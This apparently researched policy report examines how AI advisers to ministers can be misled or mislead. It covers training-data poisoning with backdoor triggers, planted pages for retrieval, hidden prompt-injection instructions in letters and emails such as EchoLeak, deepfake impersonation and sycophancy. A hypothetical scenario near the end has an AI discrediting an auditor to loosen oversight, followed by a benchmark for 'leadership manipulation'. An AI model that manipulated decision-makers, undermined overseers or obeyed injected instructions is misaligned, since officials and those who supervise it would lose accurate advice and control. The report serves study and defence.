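Earlier research assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would be an unrealistic amount of text for a large model. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) challenged that assumption. The team, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, which were meant to make a model produce gibberish whenever its input contained a particular phrase and behave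 normally otherwise.

The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up only 0.00016 per cent of their training data. The extra clean text did not weaken the attack, possibly because larger models learn more from each example. The team saw a similar pattern with a trigger that made a model switch from English to German, and with one introduced in later training that made a model comply with harmful requests.

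A milling company could publish 250 documents, but the study does not show that doing so would produce a favourable grain brief. Producing gibberish and switching language are simple behaviours, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether subtler ones need more documents. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the language trigger. The team did not test whether poisoning survives the long process by which developers turn a raw model into a usable assistant, and they stress that they have not demonstrated a complete attack.

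Timing also makes poisoning a model's training data difficult, because the developer gathers that data well before release, when no one can know which minister will face which decision. Anyone who wants to influence a single upcoming brief would do better to plant pages for the system to retrieve. Poisoning makes more sense for someone with a lasting interest, such as a foreign state that wants softer advice about itself for years. Officials would be unlikely to notice it because the model would behave normally in nearly every conversation, so the developer's checks on its data offer the best chance of catching it.

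### A government that puts pressure on its suppliers

Governments can openly influence models through their purchasing rules. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), President Trump's order of 23 July, requires US agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. The first is truth-seeking, which includes accuracy and admitting uncertainty. The second is ideological neutrality, which bars developers from intentionally building in partisan or ideological judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

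The order's stated aim is reliable output. It cites a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures, including the Pope and the Founding Fathers, when users asked for pictures of them. It also describes diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as an ideology that distorts AI. Trump was blunter. Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) quotes him as saying that Americans do not want "woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models".

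Read literally, the second principle would help the grain minister, since it arguably forbids a hidden instruction to favour trade restrictions. In December 2025 the White House budget office (OMB) issued *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, which explains how agencies should apply the order. Agencies must request basic documents about the model and a way for users to report answers that break the principles. They may also request system prompts, the results of political bias tests and details of any changes by a company that resells the model. The grain employee's instruction would appear among those optional items, so an agency that requested only the minimum would miss it. The memo exempts national security systems, although OMB encourages agencies to apply the guidance to them, and it expires after two years unless OMB extends it.

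Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025) observed that the guidance resembles how a government would treat any high-risk contract, and that it uses the word "woke" only in the title of Trump's order. Hickok (2026), in Lawfare, thought the guidance was too weak because it lets suppliers evaluate themselves and barely scrutinises existing contracts.

The more fundamental objection is that a government that decides what counts as ideological can tilt its own advice. Suppose a brief on farm support includes a finding that banks lend less to farmers from one ethnic group. The order condemns suppressing facts about race, so a supplier that removed a sound finding would be breaking the rule it meant to obey. But the finding may be disputed, and if the government judges it to be ideology, the supplier could lose the contract and have to pay for removing its system.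 It would be safer for the supplier to train the model to leave such findings out. No official would have to ask for this, and the minister reading the brief would never learn that the finding existed.

A reasonable argument for setting terms is that without them a government would get the political choices of a developer no one elected. Public rules are also easier to challenge than demands made in a private phone call, as the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the federal government, found when it turned the principles into a contract clause. Its June 2026 draft required suppliers to "ensure" compliance and listed ways that bias could enter a model, including training data, retrieval sources and system prompts. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, add that the government could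 run unannounced tests and keep its methods secret unless it used the results against a supplier.

GSA dropped most of this after receiving more than 75 comments. The final clause calls for "reasonable efforts" at accuracy and objectivity, according to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, and requires suppliers to report within seven days any material change that makes a model significantly more biased. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) describes the accuracy duty as replacing the two principles. But agencies can still request documents connected with those principles, according to *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026). The government also keeps the right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and to suspend them at any time.

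Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Will that the government should test for bias. But she did not know what "unsolicited ideological content" meant and feared it could be code for views that officials dislike. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology said that an administration with a political agenda could stretch even the accuracy duty, though the shorter clause left less room for this than the drafts. Both were describing what a government could do with the clause, not something it had done. A fair way to judge the government's use of the clause would be to see whether it publishes its benchmarks and whether a later administration with opposite politics could accept them.

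A supplier has good reason to take the pressure seriously, because a dispute with one department could lose it the business of every federal agency. *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (Burr & Forman, March 2026) described an order to all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company's dispute with the Defense Department. That dispute was reportedly about which uses the company would permit, rather than about its model's output.

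Pressure on a supplier can also affect officials who never agreed to the terms. If a company finds it cheaper to train one model for all its customers, changes made to satisfy Washington will also reach legislators, opposition parties and foreign ministries. A new US government contract clause, in force since 19 October 2026, requires suppliers to disclose whether they have modified a model at a foreign government's request or to meet its rules, according to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*. Ministries in other countries that rely on American models could ask their suppliers the same question about the United States.

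## How could outsiders alter the information that reaches an official?

An outsider who wants to influence a minister's decision on grain exports, due within days, can change what the minister's AI model reads, or what the minister reads and hears directly. This may take no more than a website, an email account or a phone. Altering the model itself requires access to the company behind it or, as with data poisoning, a long wait for the next round of training. States at war have long tried to deceive each other's leaders in similar ways, but AI makes forgery cheaper. AI systems also now read on officials' behalf, so a forger no longer has to fool a person first.

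### Pages planted for retrieval

Anyone who can get pages into a chatbot's search results can influence its answer. Carl Miller, who studies information warfare with the British think tank Demos, calls this "RAG poisoning", after retrieval-augmented generation, the technical name for answering from fetched documents. Miller points out in *AI Manipulation* (2026) that it works on the live web. The attacker doesn't need access to the model itself.

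Suppose the milling company publishes eight pages under different names, each putting the cost of a restriction at 4 billion and worded to match what a ministry would search for. Suppose also that there are twenty genuine estimates, which average 10 billion. If the system fetches the ten best matches and eight are fakes, the average across those ten is 5.2 billion, assuming the two genuine ones also average 10 billion. An analyst who read all twenty genuine estimates along with the eight fakes would get about 8.3 billion. The fakes therefore distort the average much more when a system reads only the top matches.

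Outsiders can sometimes change AI answers cheaply by publishing a few false web pages. A technology reporter wrote one blog post naming himself the world's best hot-dog-eating tech reporter, and leading AI tools cited it as fact within 24 hours, according to The News International's *You can easily trick AI into spreading lies, experts warn*. Caixin Global's *How Gamed AI Answers Can Lead Investors Astray* (2026) describes a demonstration on Chinese state television in which just over ten fake articles about an invented fitness wristband got two AI models to rank it highly within days. Both tests were easy because nobody had written anything true about either subject. Companies also sell a legal version of the technique, called generative engine optimisation, to brands that want to appear in AI answers. Miller counts more than 50 such firms.

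For the Demos paper *GEO for Geopolitics*, Miller, Perry and Devine tested how AI models respond to claims from a real propaganda operation, the Foundation to Battle Injustice, which poses as a human rights group. Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late leader of Russia's Wagner mercenaries, founded it in 2021, and the US and the EU have sanctioned it. The researchers took 50 claims from ten of its articles, wrote prompts about them in English, French and German, and collected 3,000 responses from five models. In 16.6 per cent of the responses, the model endorsed the claims, repeated them uncritically or presented them as a legitimate part of the debate. In another 30.9 per cent, it discussed the subject without telling the user that the source was under sanctions, and in 52 per cent it rejected or debunked the claims in some way.

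Miller calls these "frontier" models, but they included GPT-4.1 Mini and Mistral Small 3.2, which are small and cheap. OpenAI replied that its model was available only to developers and has since been retired (Nilsson-Julien, 2026, *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*). The prompts also came from the operation's own stories, so the 16.6 per cent figure does not measure how often models answer ordinary questions about Ukraine wrongly. However, one of those stories claimed that Ukraine puts dead soldiers into meat products. If a model can treat that claim as credible, it is unlikely to detect a grain estimate that is slightly too low.

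The operation's pages were well suited to AI models. Demos found that 98 per cent of the pages it audited let AI crawlers take unlimited text, and the articles were full of statistics and invented attributions, with few hedges. Models cited the material through 437 different links, because a group of sites repeated the same content and made one source look like many. A ministry that asks a model for "at least three independent sources" would get sources that only look independent.

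Some operations also create their own expert institutes. The International Burke Institute presents itself as an expert community based in Israel, with research papers and its own index of national sovereignty. In *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, Brandt found that it listed at least three current and former experts from her own organisation, the Council on Foreign Relations, none of whom had heard of the institute. It appears to be at the centre of a Russian campaign that OpenAI exposed. OpenAI judged in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* that the campaign reached relatively small audiences. That is reassuring about voters but much less so about ministers, because an operation can reach a minister through a single brief that cites its institute.

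### How often do ordinary questions bring up planted pages?

Researchers disagree most about the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites that began appearing in 2023. By one estimate, it publishes more than 3.6 million articles a year. Many researchers suspect that the network is really targeting AI systems, a tactic they call "LLM grooming".

An audit by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, made the network famous. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A well-funded Moscow-based global 'news' network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools*, reported that ten leading AI tools repeated the network's false claims 33 per cent of the time. The audit used 15 falsehoods, according to The Daily Declaration (2025). A year earlier, NewsGuard had found a rate of 32 per cent using 57 prompts about a different Russian operation, which ran fake American local newspapers, according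 to Axios' *Leading chatbots are spreading Russian propaganda* (2024).

*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) reports a much lower figure. The researchers put 13 prompts to four chatbots, repeatedly and from two countries, and only 21 of the 416 answers (5 per cent) supported disinformation. Thirty-four answers cited Pravda sites, but only four did so to support a false claim. The researchers also criticised NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of prompts, for choosing obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters, and for counting answers in which the chatbot had flagged the claim as disinformation.

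Alyukov and colleagues conclude that chatbots cite sites like Pravda because they find nothing better in a "data void", a subject on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. Nearly all the Pravda citations came in reply to narrow questions that closely matched Pravda's own stories. The researchers also conclude that ordinary users will rarely see such citations.

Later audits mostly support the idea that flooding the web achieves little by itself. AI assistants cited the Pravda network in only 2 of 30 queries by the German broadcaster NDR, according to Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty*. Defence24's *Russia did not need to take over artificial intelligence* describes a much larger study of the 2026 Latvian and Swedish elections, by a NATO research centre in Riga. Of 4,531 citations of sources that the researchers classed as hostile, 44 were to the Pravda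 network. The assistants cited Russia's foreign ministry and long-established outlets such as Sputnik far more often.

*LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026) examined 18,263 AI answers about the Latvian election and found hostile-state sources in 34.6 per cent of those in Russian, 9.8 per cent of those in English and 4 per cent of those in Latvian. An answer can cite such a source without repeating a false claim, and the rate did not rise before the election, although a rise would be expected if somebody had been planting material for it. Still, an analyst who searches in Russian for Black Sea harvest figures is likely to see different sources from a colleague who searches in English. The wording of the question also mattered. Hostile-state sources appeared in 80 per cent of answers to questions about discrimination against Russian speakers, compared with 56.7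 per cent of answers to neutral questions about minority-language rights.

For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard asked six chatbots 30 questions about recent Russian, Chinese and Iranian falsehoods. The chatbots debunked the falsehoods about three-quarters of the time. They failed less often than ordinary search results did, though the AI summaries above those results failed more often. Google objected that such questions are rare and that many answers counted as failures contained useful context.

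The results are much worse for data voids, which are subjects with little or no mainstream coverage. Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) looked only at such subjects and found that Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-directed or Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70 per cent of 128 answers each. The figure is close to a worst case, because "contested" is a loose category and the researchers chose the subjects for their thin coverage.

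The dispute is largely about what counts as an ordinary question. Members of the public rarely ask highly specific questions about poorly covered subjects, but ministry staff do so routinely. Few journalists will have written about what a three-month restriction on one country's grain exports would cost this year, so the milling company may be able to fill an existing gap in coverage without having to create one. That difference matters for assigning blame, but it doesn't change what the brief says.

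### The false video about James Talarico

Breaking news creates a data void that lasts for hours. On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video appeared in which a man posing as a former student accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the US Senate and a former teacher, of sexual assault. The video was probably AI-generated, and more than 850,000 people viewed it in its first day, before X suspended the account. Researchers at Graphika, Alethea and Clemson University tied the network behind it to Storm-1516, a Russian operation, according to IBTimes UK's *Russia-Linked AI Fakes Steal Real Americans' Identities To Target Democratic Senate Candidates* (2026).

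Almost 24 hours after the video appeared, Google's Gemini and AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the false claim when NewsGuard asked about it, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. AI Overview supported the claim with citations that did not mention the matter. In a fact-check published on 21 October, the real Zyon Lewis said he was not the man in the video (Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows Man Claiming to Be Ex-Student of Democratic Senate Nominee* (2026)).

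Storm-1516 may not have been aiming at chatbots. It had made a similar accusation against the Democratic governor Tim Walz in 2024, and the AI tools may have just picked up what was circulating. A false report on Thursday afternoon that a neighbouring country had banned its own exports would only have to go uncorrected until Friday to mislead the grain minister.

### Instructions hidden in documents and email

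A prompt injection is text that an AI system mistakes for an instruction, so it doesn't have to be convincing as evidence the way a planted page does. In the grain case, the milling company could send the ministry an ordinary letter with an extra line in white type on a white background, telling any AI system to leave out estimates above 5 billion. The staff member who opened the letter would see nothing odd. The ministry can't simply ignore such letters, because what farmers and millers write is part of the evidence.

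The best-known case involving a workplace assistant is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that the security company Aim Security disclosed in June 2025. Its researchers showed that an outsider could exploit the flaw by sending an employee a single email containing instructions for Copilot. When the employee later asked about a related subject, Copilot retrieved the email along with other files and followed the instructions, which could make it send confidential material to the attacker. The employee did not have to click on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said that no customers had been affected.

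EchoLeak was a way to steal information, but the same weakness also lets attackers change advice. The researcher Michael Bargury showed at a security conference in 2024 that a planted email could make Copilot answer a question about a supplier's bank details with the attacker's account number. Replacing a cost estimate would be no harder. Microsoft fixed the EchoLeak flaw, but language models still receive instructions and data through the same channel, so AI suppliers can make further injections harder but can't yet rule them out.

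### Impersonating someone the official trusts

An attacker can also bypass the AI adviser and use AI to imitate a person. In September 2024 Ben Cardin, then chair of the US Senate's foreign relations committee, received an email asking for a video call. It appeared to come from Dmytro Kuleba, who had just left office as Ukraine's foreign minister. The man on the call looked and sounded like Kuleba, but he asked politically loaded questions about the coming election and pressed Cardin on whether he supported firing long-range missiles into Russia. These questions were out of character for Kuleba, so Cardin and his staff ended the call. The State Department confirmed that the caller was not Kuleba, and Senate security officials warned other offices in a notice that Punchbowl News obtained.

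In June 2025 somebody impersonated Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, on the messaging app Signal, using a display name that looked like his official email address. The impostor contacted at least five people, including three foreign ministers, a governor and a member of Congress, and left AI-generated voice messages for at least two of them. The State Department warned its diplomats in a cable dated 3 July, which the Washington Post reported. Public accounts don't establish who first raised the alarm, but Rubio said that foreign ministers had been calling him since he took office to check whether he had just texted them. Officials described the attempts as unsuccessful.

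Cardin's office became suspicious because of what the caller said, not how he looked. An impostor who asked for nothing might have raised less suspicion. In the grain case, someone imitating the voice of a neighbouring country's trade minister could call on Thursday evening and mention, as a courtesy, that his government will stop exports on Monday. The minister who took the call would then expect a shortage and want the restriction more. An honest brief would not help, because the false information would reach the minister by phone. Calling back on a known number would expose the lie, but only if someone thought to do it.

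### Invented public opinion

Many officials also judge what the public wants partly by the letters they receive. Suppose the trade ministry has 500 genuine letters about the grain restriction, 200 for it and 300 against. If the milling company sends 1,500 more in favour, in the names of worried parents and bakers, the share of letters in favour rises from 40 to 85 per cent, and an AI system that sorts the letters would accurately report that figure.

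In *The Potential Impact of Emerging Technologies on Democratic Representation* (2023), the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner tested whether legislators' offices would treat AI-written letters as real. In 2020 they emailed 32,398 letters to 7,132 US state legislators on six issues, including gun control, health and education. Students wrote some of the letters, and GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, wrote the rest. The reply rate was less than two percentage points lower for GPT-3's letters than for the students', and on some issues there was almost no gap.

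The experiment predates ChatGPT by two years, and current models write far better letters, so the small gap has probably closed. Another limitation is that the experiment measured replies, which staff often write from a template. A reply shows that the office took the sender for a constituent, but it is weak evidence of whether the legislator's view changed.

In June 2025 the board of Southern California's air quality agency voted down rules meant to discourage gas heaters, after receiving more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules. The Los Angeles Times later reported that the emails came through a platform that advertises its use of AI, and that some supposed senders told the agency they had not written the emails. The board might well have voted the same way without the emails. Foreign operators can also use AI to pass as locals. OpenAI found that the people behind the Burke Institute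 campaign had ChatGPT write social media comments in English and remove any linguistic clues that they were Russian.

A chatbot can sometimes reveal that public support for a cause is invented. When NPR's testers asked ChatGPT how many people had signed an online petition for the resignation of Taiwan's president, it answered that the numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts, not from audited data. A chatbot can't check letters sent to a ministry in this way, because nobody has published anything about who sent them.

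### Cost, reach and discovery

| Route | Cost to the attacker | Reach | Ease of discovery | Furthest documented success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted pages | A few websites and some days | Anyone who asks a matching question | Easy for someone who checks who is behind each source, hard from the brief alone | Public chatbots, AI search and models sold to developers |
| Prompt injection | One email or document, plus the skill to get past filters | Whoever's assistant reads it | Hard for the reader, easier for the supplier | A workplace assistant, in researchers' tests |
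| Impersonation | A voice recording and a way to make contact | A few people at a time | Easy, with one call to the real person | Senator Cardin joined a call; an impostor contacted three foreign ministers |
| Invented public opinion | Very little per letter, plus plausible names | A whole legislature or agency | Hard letter by letter, easier by contacting supposed senders | Thousands of state legislators' offices, in an experiment; a Californian regulator |

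Impersonation is the only one of these attacks publicly known to have reached a named national politician, and the target noticed. No public case shows a planted page or a hidden instruction in a named decision-maker's brief, but this is only partly reassuring because those attacks are harder to detect. The real Kuleba and the real Rubio could both say that they had not called. If a cost estimate comes from an institute that doesn't exist, there is nobody to deny it, and a minister who acted on it might never find out. Several leaders also consult chatbots from the same companies whose chatbots the audits tested, so a planted page could reach them the same way it reaches other users.

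## Could an AI adviser mislead an official with nobody directing it?

An AI adviser can give slanted advice even when nobody has tampered with it and nobody stands to gain. Training can give a model a habit of pleasing its users, which researchers have measured repeatedly. It might also give a model an aim of its own, though there is much less evidence for that.

These two causes would distort different advice. A sycophantic system gives two ministers with opposite wishes different estimates of what the grain restriction would cost. A system with its own aim might give both ministers the right figure, because the price of grain is irrelevant to that aim, and slant its advice only when the ministry asked how closely to supervise its AI systems.

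### Why models learn to please

Developers train models on raters' choices between competing answers, and sycophancy probably starts with those raters. If they pick the more agreeable of two equally accurate answers 55 per cent of the time, training on many thousands of comparisons would push the model towards flattery, even though nobody asked for it. Feedback from ordinary users can do the same. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it had made the model excessively flattering, and blamed its own emphasis on short-term feedback.

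A model can please people without agreeing with them. If a minister writes "I think I panicked over the harvest figures", the reply "You acted prudently" contradicts her but still tells her what she would like to hear. A test that counts only agreement would miss this.

Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* reports that models asked for advice were 49 per cent more likely than humans to affirm the person's existing view. That research concerned relationship advice, where there is seldom a correct answer to check, so the figure may not apply to cost estimates. Conlon and Schwardmann studied a wider range of decisions. Their standard chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the user's initial leaning, and users saw on average about five supporting arguments for every three opposing ones. Most users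 still saw some opposing arguments, which may be why the advice did not push them further in the direction they already leaned.

Competition for users could make this worse if people like flattery. Conlon and Schwardmann found little sign of that. They sent the same opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies. On average, these models were about as sycophantic as the one in their experiment, and sycophancy showed no clear rise over time. Participants also found a deliberately more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable. But they were making decisions in an experiment, and a minister whose policy has been under attack all week may want reassurance more than they did.

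To fit its advice to an official, a system needs information about what the official wants. The prompt often contains this information, but earlier conversations can too. MIT's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable* describes research in which models fitted their answers to a user's politics only when the conversation had revealed something about those politics. Users said the models had identified their political views correctly about half the time. Long conversations sometimes made models more agreeable even when the text was random and unrelated to the user. A minister who has used the same chatbot for months may therefore get an answer to a neutral question that is slanted, possibly toward views she doesn't hold.

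### An adviser that values both accuracy and approval

In Egorov and Sonin's model, the AI has more information than the person it advises about some fact that matters to the decision. Its objective combines accuracy with the person's perceived welfare (roughly, how well off the person feels after reading), so it has an incentive to tilt its message towards what the person would like to believe. People who underestimate this incentive mistake the tilt for information, so two ministers with opposite politics can form different beliefs about the same fact after consulting the same adviser. People who expect the tilt can filter out its predictable part, but they still learn less than they would from an honest adviser.

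It is easy to see why expecting the tilt helps, and harder to see why it isn't enough. The following formula is a much simpler illustration and not Egorov and Sonin's own model. Let s be the true cost of the grain restriction, b the cost the minister hopes for, and m the cost the adviser reports. The adviser picks m to minimise

(m − s)² + k(m − b)²

The first term is a penalty for being wrong and the second is a penalty for disappointing the minister. The number k sets how much disappointment matters compared with error. Setting the derivative to zero gives (m − s) + k(m − b) = 0, and therefore

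m = (s + kb) / (1 + k)

With a true cost of 10 billion, a hoped-for cost of 4 billion and k = 0.5, the adviser reports (10 + 2) / 1.5 = 8 billion. It would report 6 billion if the true cost were 7 billion, and 10 billion if the true cost were 13 billion. These reports are too low, and they are also too close together because each extra billion of true cost raises the report by only two-thirds of a billion.

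A minister who knew both k and b could undo this exactly by multiplying the reported 8 billion by 1.5 and subtracting 2, which gives the true 10 billion. But reports are never that precise. If the brief rounds to whole billions, an honest adviser would report true costs of 10 billion and 10.6 billion as 10 and 11. The tilted figures, 8 and 8.4, would both appear as 8, and no correction could recover the difference. Correcting the tilt also enlarges random errors. If misread tables and similar slips put a random error of about 1 billion into the reported figure, multiplying by 1.5 turns it into an error of 1.5 billion. The minister would have to average 2.25 independent briefs (1.5 squared) to match the accuracy of one honest brief.

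She also has to guess k. If she thinks the adviser puts half as much weight on pleasing her as it really does, her correction gives 9 billion. If she thinks it puts twice as much, she gets 12 billion. A wrong guess about b can cause a larger error. Suppose the system has mistaken her for an opponent of the restriction who hopes the cost is 16 billion. It reports 12 billion, she assumes it has lowered the figure to please her, and she corrects it to 16 billion, which is further from the truth than the figure in the brief.

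Egorov and Sonin also find that greater sophistication can help people interpret advice better and yet make the advice itself worse. This might happen in the illustration if the adviser's second penalty depended on what the minister believes after she corrects the figure. Because she raises every figure, the adviser has to start lower to please her. With the same numbers, it reports about 6.8 billion, she corrects that only to 8.2 billion, and each extra billion of real cost now raises the report by less than half a billion. A ministry that trained its staff to distrust flattering figures could thus lead its adviser to understate costs further, at least if developers kept training the system on the staff's approval.

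Knowledge of the subject has no such drawback in their model. Better-informed people receive more informative and less slanted advice. A trade official who can roughly estimate the cost of an export restriction may therefore get a better brief than a newcomer would from the same system.

### Why wishes and beliefs that diverge are the dangerous combination

An example helps explain Egorov and Sonin's finding that distortion matters most when preferences and prior beliefs diverge. Suppose a bread shortage would cost 9.5 billion, so a restriction that costs 10 billion is narrowly not worth it. Two ministers hope the restriction costs 4 billion, and both receive the tilted report of 8 billion. Neither suspects a tilt, so each settles on 6 billion, halfway between what she expected and the report's figure.

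One of the ministers already expected the restriction to cost 4 billion. The tilted report raises her estimate to 6 billion. An honest report would have raised it to 7 billion, and she would still have restricted exports. The other minister wanted the restriction but privately expected it to cost 10 billion. An honest report would have confirmed this, and she would have left exports alone. The tilted report lowers her estimate to 9 billion, so the flattery leads the minister who had been right to restrict them.

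This example uses convenient numbers to show one way the result can arise, but doesn't prove it. It also depends on the decision being close, though close decisions are common in government because staff tend to settle the easy ones before they reach the minister. Egorov and Sonin add that varying a person's stated preferences and beliefs separately can reveal how strongly an AI's advice responds to the facts, which makes the theory testable.

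### Misleading people with true facts

Forbidding an AI adviser to write anything false may not stop it from misleading a ministry. *Generative AI as Economic Agents* (2024) gives an example in which a shopper can buy product A or product B, and an AI may reveal one of B's two features. The AI never gains by lying and gets nothing extra from either sale. It is rewarded for perceived helpfulness, meaning how much its advice appears at that moment to improve the shopper's prospects. If one feature of B is good and the other is bad, the shopper would be better off with A. Revealing the bad feature would not change the shopper's plan to buy A, so it would bring the AI no reward. Revealing the good feature makes switching to B look worthwhile, so the AI reveals that one and the shopper buys the wrong product.

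The grain minister could be misled in the same way even if she had no hopes about the cost. A brief that changes her mind will tend to seem more useful to her than one that supports carrying on as before. A system that developers had trained to seem helpful might therefore favour true facts that support taking action, and over many decisions this could tilt a government towards acting.

The United Nations University describes a mathematical model from MIT in which a rational user talks to a chatbot that states only verified facts but selects them to suit the user. Each fact slightly raises the user's confidence in a false belief, and over dozens of replies the user becomes convinced, however sceptical they were at the start.

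The effect depends on how one-sided the selection is. Suppose the minister thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the restriction is affordable, and each fact on one side is 1.2 times more likely to turn up if that side is right than if it is wrong. After 16 facts in favour, she would put the chance at 82 per cent. If the system instead gave her ten facts in favour and six against, close to the ratio that Conlon and Schwardmann measured, she would reach only 34 per cent. Both calculations assume that she treats the facts as a fair sample and that they don't all come from the same study. The gap suggests that the opposing arguments a sycophantic system includes can matter more than its tone.

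### The minister's own assumptions, returned as analysis

Keren Yarhi-Milo, a political scientist who studies how leaders judge their adversaries, applied the worry about sycophancy to heads of government in *What Happens When AI Is the President's Advisor?* (2026). She sees a real risk that AI will amplify leaders' biases by repeating their assumptions back to them "with the authority of objective analysis".

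Authority matters most in this argument, because leaders have always had people who agree with them. When a junior official praises the restriction, the minister can remember that the official wants a promotion. A chatbot has no career, and its agreement may come with a table of costs and a list of sources. If the minister's own guess of 4 billion goes into the prompt and comes back in a formatted brief, she may count it as a second opinion.

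Some evidence suggests that people trust advice they recognise as flattering. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants decided on a donation after talking to a chatbot, talking to another person or receiving no advice. They judged the chatbots more sycophantic than the human advisers, but also more rational, trustworthy and convincing. Some of that trust was probably deserved, because the chatbots had shared more facts and justified their recommendations more often. None of this changed how much people gave. The participants were also making a small decision about their own money, and their human advisers were strangers, whereas a minister would be comparing the chatbot with an adviser she has known for years.

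The severity of the risk Yarhi-Milo describes depends on what the AI replaces. A leader who replaces a candid adviser with a chatbot gets less candid advice even if the chatbot flatters only a little, but one surrounded by frightened subordinates might hear more disagreement from the chatbot, particularly if he asks for it, as Sweden's prime minister does.

### How a model could acquire an aim of its own

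In discussions of AI safety, a model has an aim of its own if its outputs keep pushing towards an outcome that neither its developer nor its user chose, whether or not it has feelings or consciousness. Such an aim could arise because training rewards results, and different dispositions can produce the same results. For example, a model rewarded for completing tasks may become disposed to do what users want, or to complete the task regardless of obstacles. When there are no obstacles, both dispositions earn the same score, so training does not favour the one the developer intended. The model's behaviour will differ between the two later, when a safety rule or a cautious official blocks the task.

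Researchers pay particular attention to advice about AI oversight because looser supervision would help a model pursue a wide range of possible aims. A model disposed to complete tasks by any means would complete more of them with wider permissions, and those permissions would also help a model with some stranger goal. This differs from a secret loyalty, which a person builds in for a reason. If nobody intended the aim, there is no conspirator for colleagues to notice, and asking who benefits will not lead an investigator to anyone responsible.

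### A scenario in which useful advice earns the trust that a lie needs

In one ending of *AI 2027*, a detailed forecast that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, an AI system gives such good advice that officials come to depend on it, although its aims differ from theirs. The same could happen on a smaller scale in the trade ministry.

Suppose an AI system's harvest forecasts beat a ministry's own for a year. The minister overrules it once, buys grain too late and is criticised in the newspapers. After that, her staff let the system sort her mail, summarise her meetings and check consultants' reports. The head of the ministry's audit unit objects to letting it place grain orders without a human signature. Some weeks later, the system writes in a routine summary that the audit unit has been delaying urgent purchases. When the minister asks for the evidence against this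 claim, the system gives her the weakest of it. A consultant's report agrees with the summary, but the consultant used the same system to draft the report. The minister moves the head of the audit unit to another post, and nobody else pursues his objection.

The system can do this without extraordinary powers of persuasion, because the false claim arrives in the same form as hundreds of true ones, several of which had also surprised her. Random checks would probably miss it. If the system gives 500 pieces of advice in a year, one of them is false and the ministry verifies 50 at random, the chance of catching the false one is 10 per cent. A claim about a colleague's motives is also harder to verify than a harvest figure.

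Sceptics point out that governments already rely on human advisers who mislead them without anyone directing it. Generals and epidemiologists often exaggerate the threats in their own fields, politicians trust some of them too much and others too little, and democracies have survived. People who take the scenario seriously answer that a human adviser reaches only a few decision-makers, who still do most of the thinking and can talk to the adviser's opponents. An AI system could advise thousands of officials at once and also summarise what those opponents write. The disagreement is partly about how capable the systems are. The most worrying versions of the scenario assume AI that outperforms people at every job they can do from a computer. Officials might then have to defer on questions they no longer understood. The danger would come from their dependence on the system, and its skill at argument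 would hardly matter.

Competing systems might expose a lie. If the minister's second chatbot came from another company and read the original documents, it could contradict the summary about the auditor. This works only if somebody gives the second chatbot those documents and the minister can judge between two confident answers. It also fails if both systems share a flaw, or if their aims lead them to support each other's claims, a possibility some researchers take seriously.

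### Tests for "leadership manipulation"

*Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (2026), by Kumarage, Bauer and colleagues at Amazon, turned part of this scenario into a test. The paper lists 20 risky behaviours in seven categories. One is "leadership manipulation", in which a model targets important decision-makers and tailors its messages to get them to reduce safety measures, speed up deployment or grant it wider permissions. Warning signs include describing safety measures as needlessly restrictive and giving different people different information. In the paper's example, a model discredits safety objections when it talks to executives while appearing compliant to safety engineers.

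The same category, which they call influence operations, also covers building trust to exploit it later and using selection and emphasis to control what people see. Together, the three behaviours closely match what happens to the auditor.

The test puts a model into 1,052 written situations and lets it decide what to do. Another AI model then applies checklists to the answer and to the model's written reasoning. Each item is weighted by how strongly it suggests trouble, and the test flags a situation if the ticked items make up more than 30 per cent of the total weight. Kumarage and colleagues ran it on 11 publicly downloadable models from six families. In the influence category, the test flagged 18.4 per cent of situations for the best model, GLM-5, and 84.9 per cent for the worst, its predecessor GLM-4.7. Results across all seven categories also varied widely.

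| Family | Share of all situations flagged |
|---|---|
| GLM | GLM-4.7: 70.5%; GLM-5: 14.5% |
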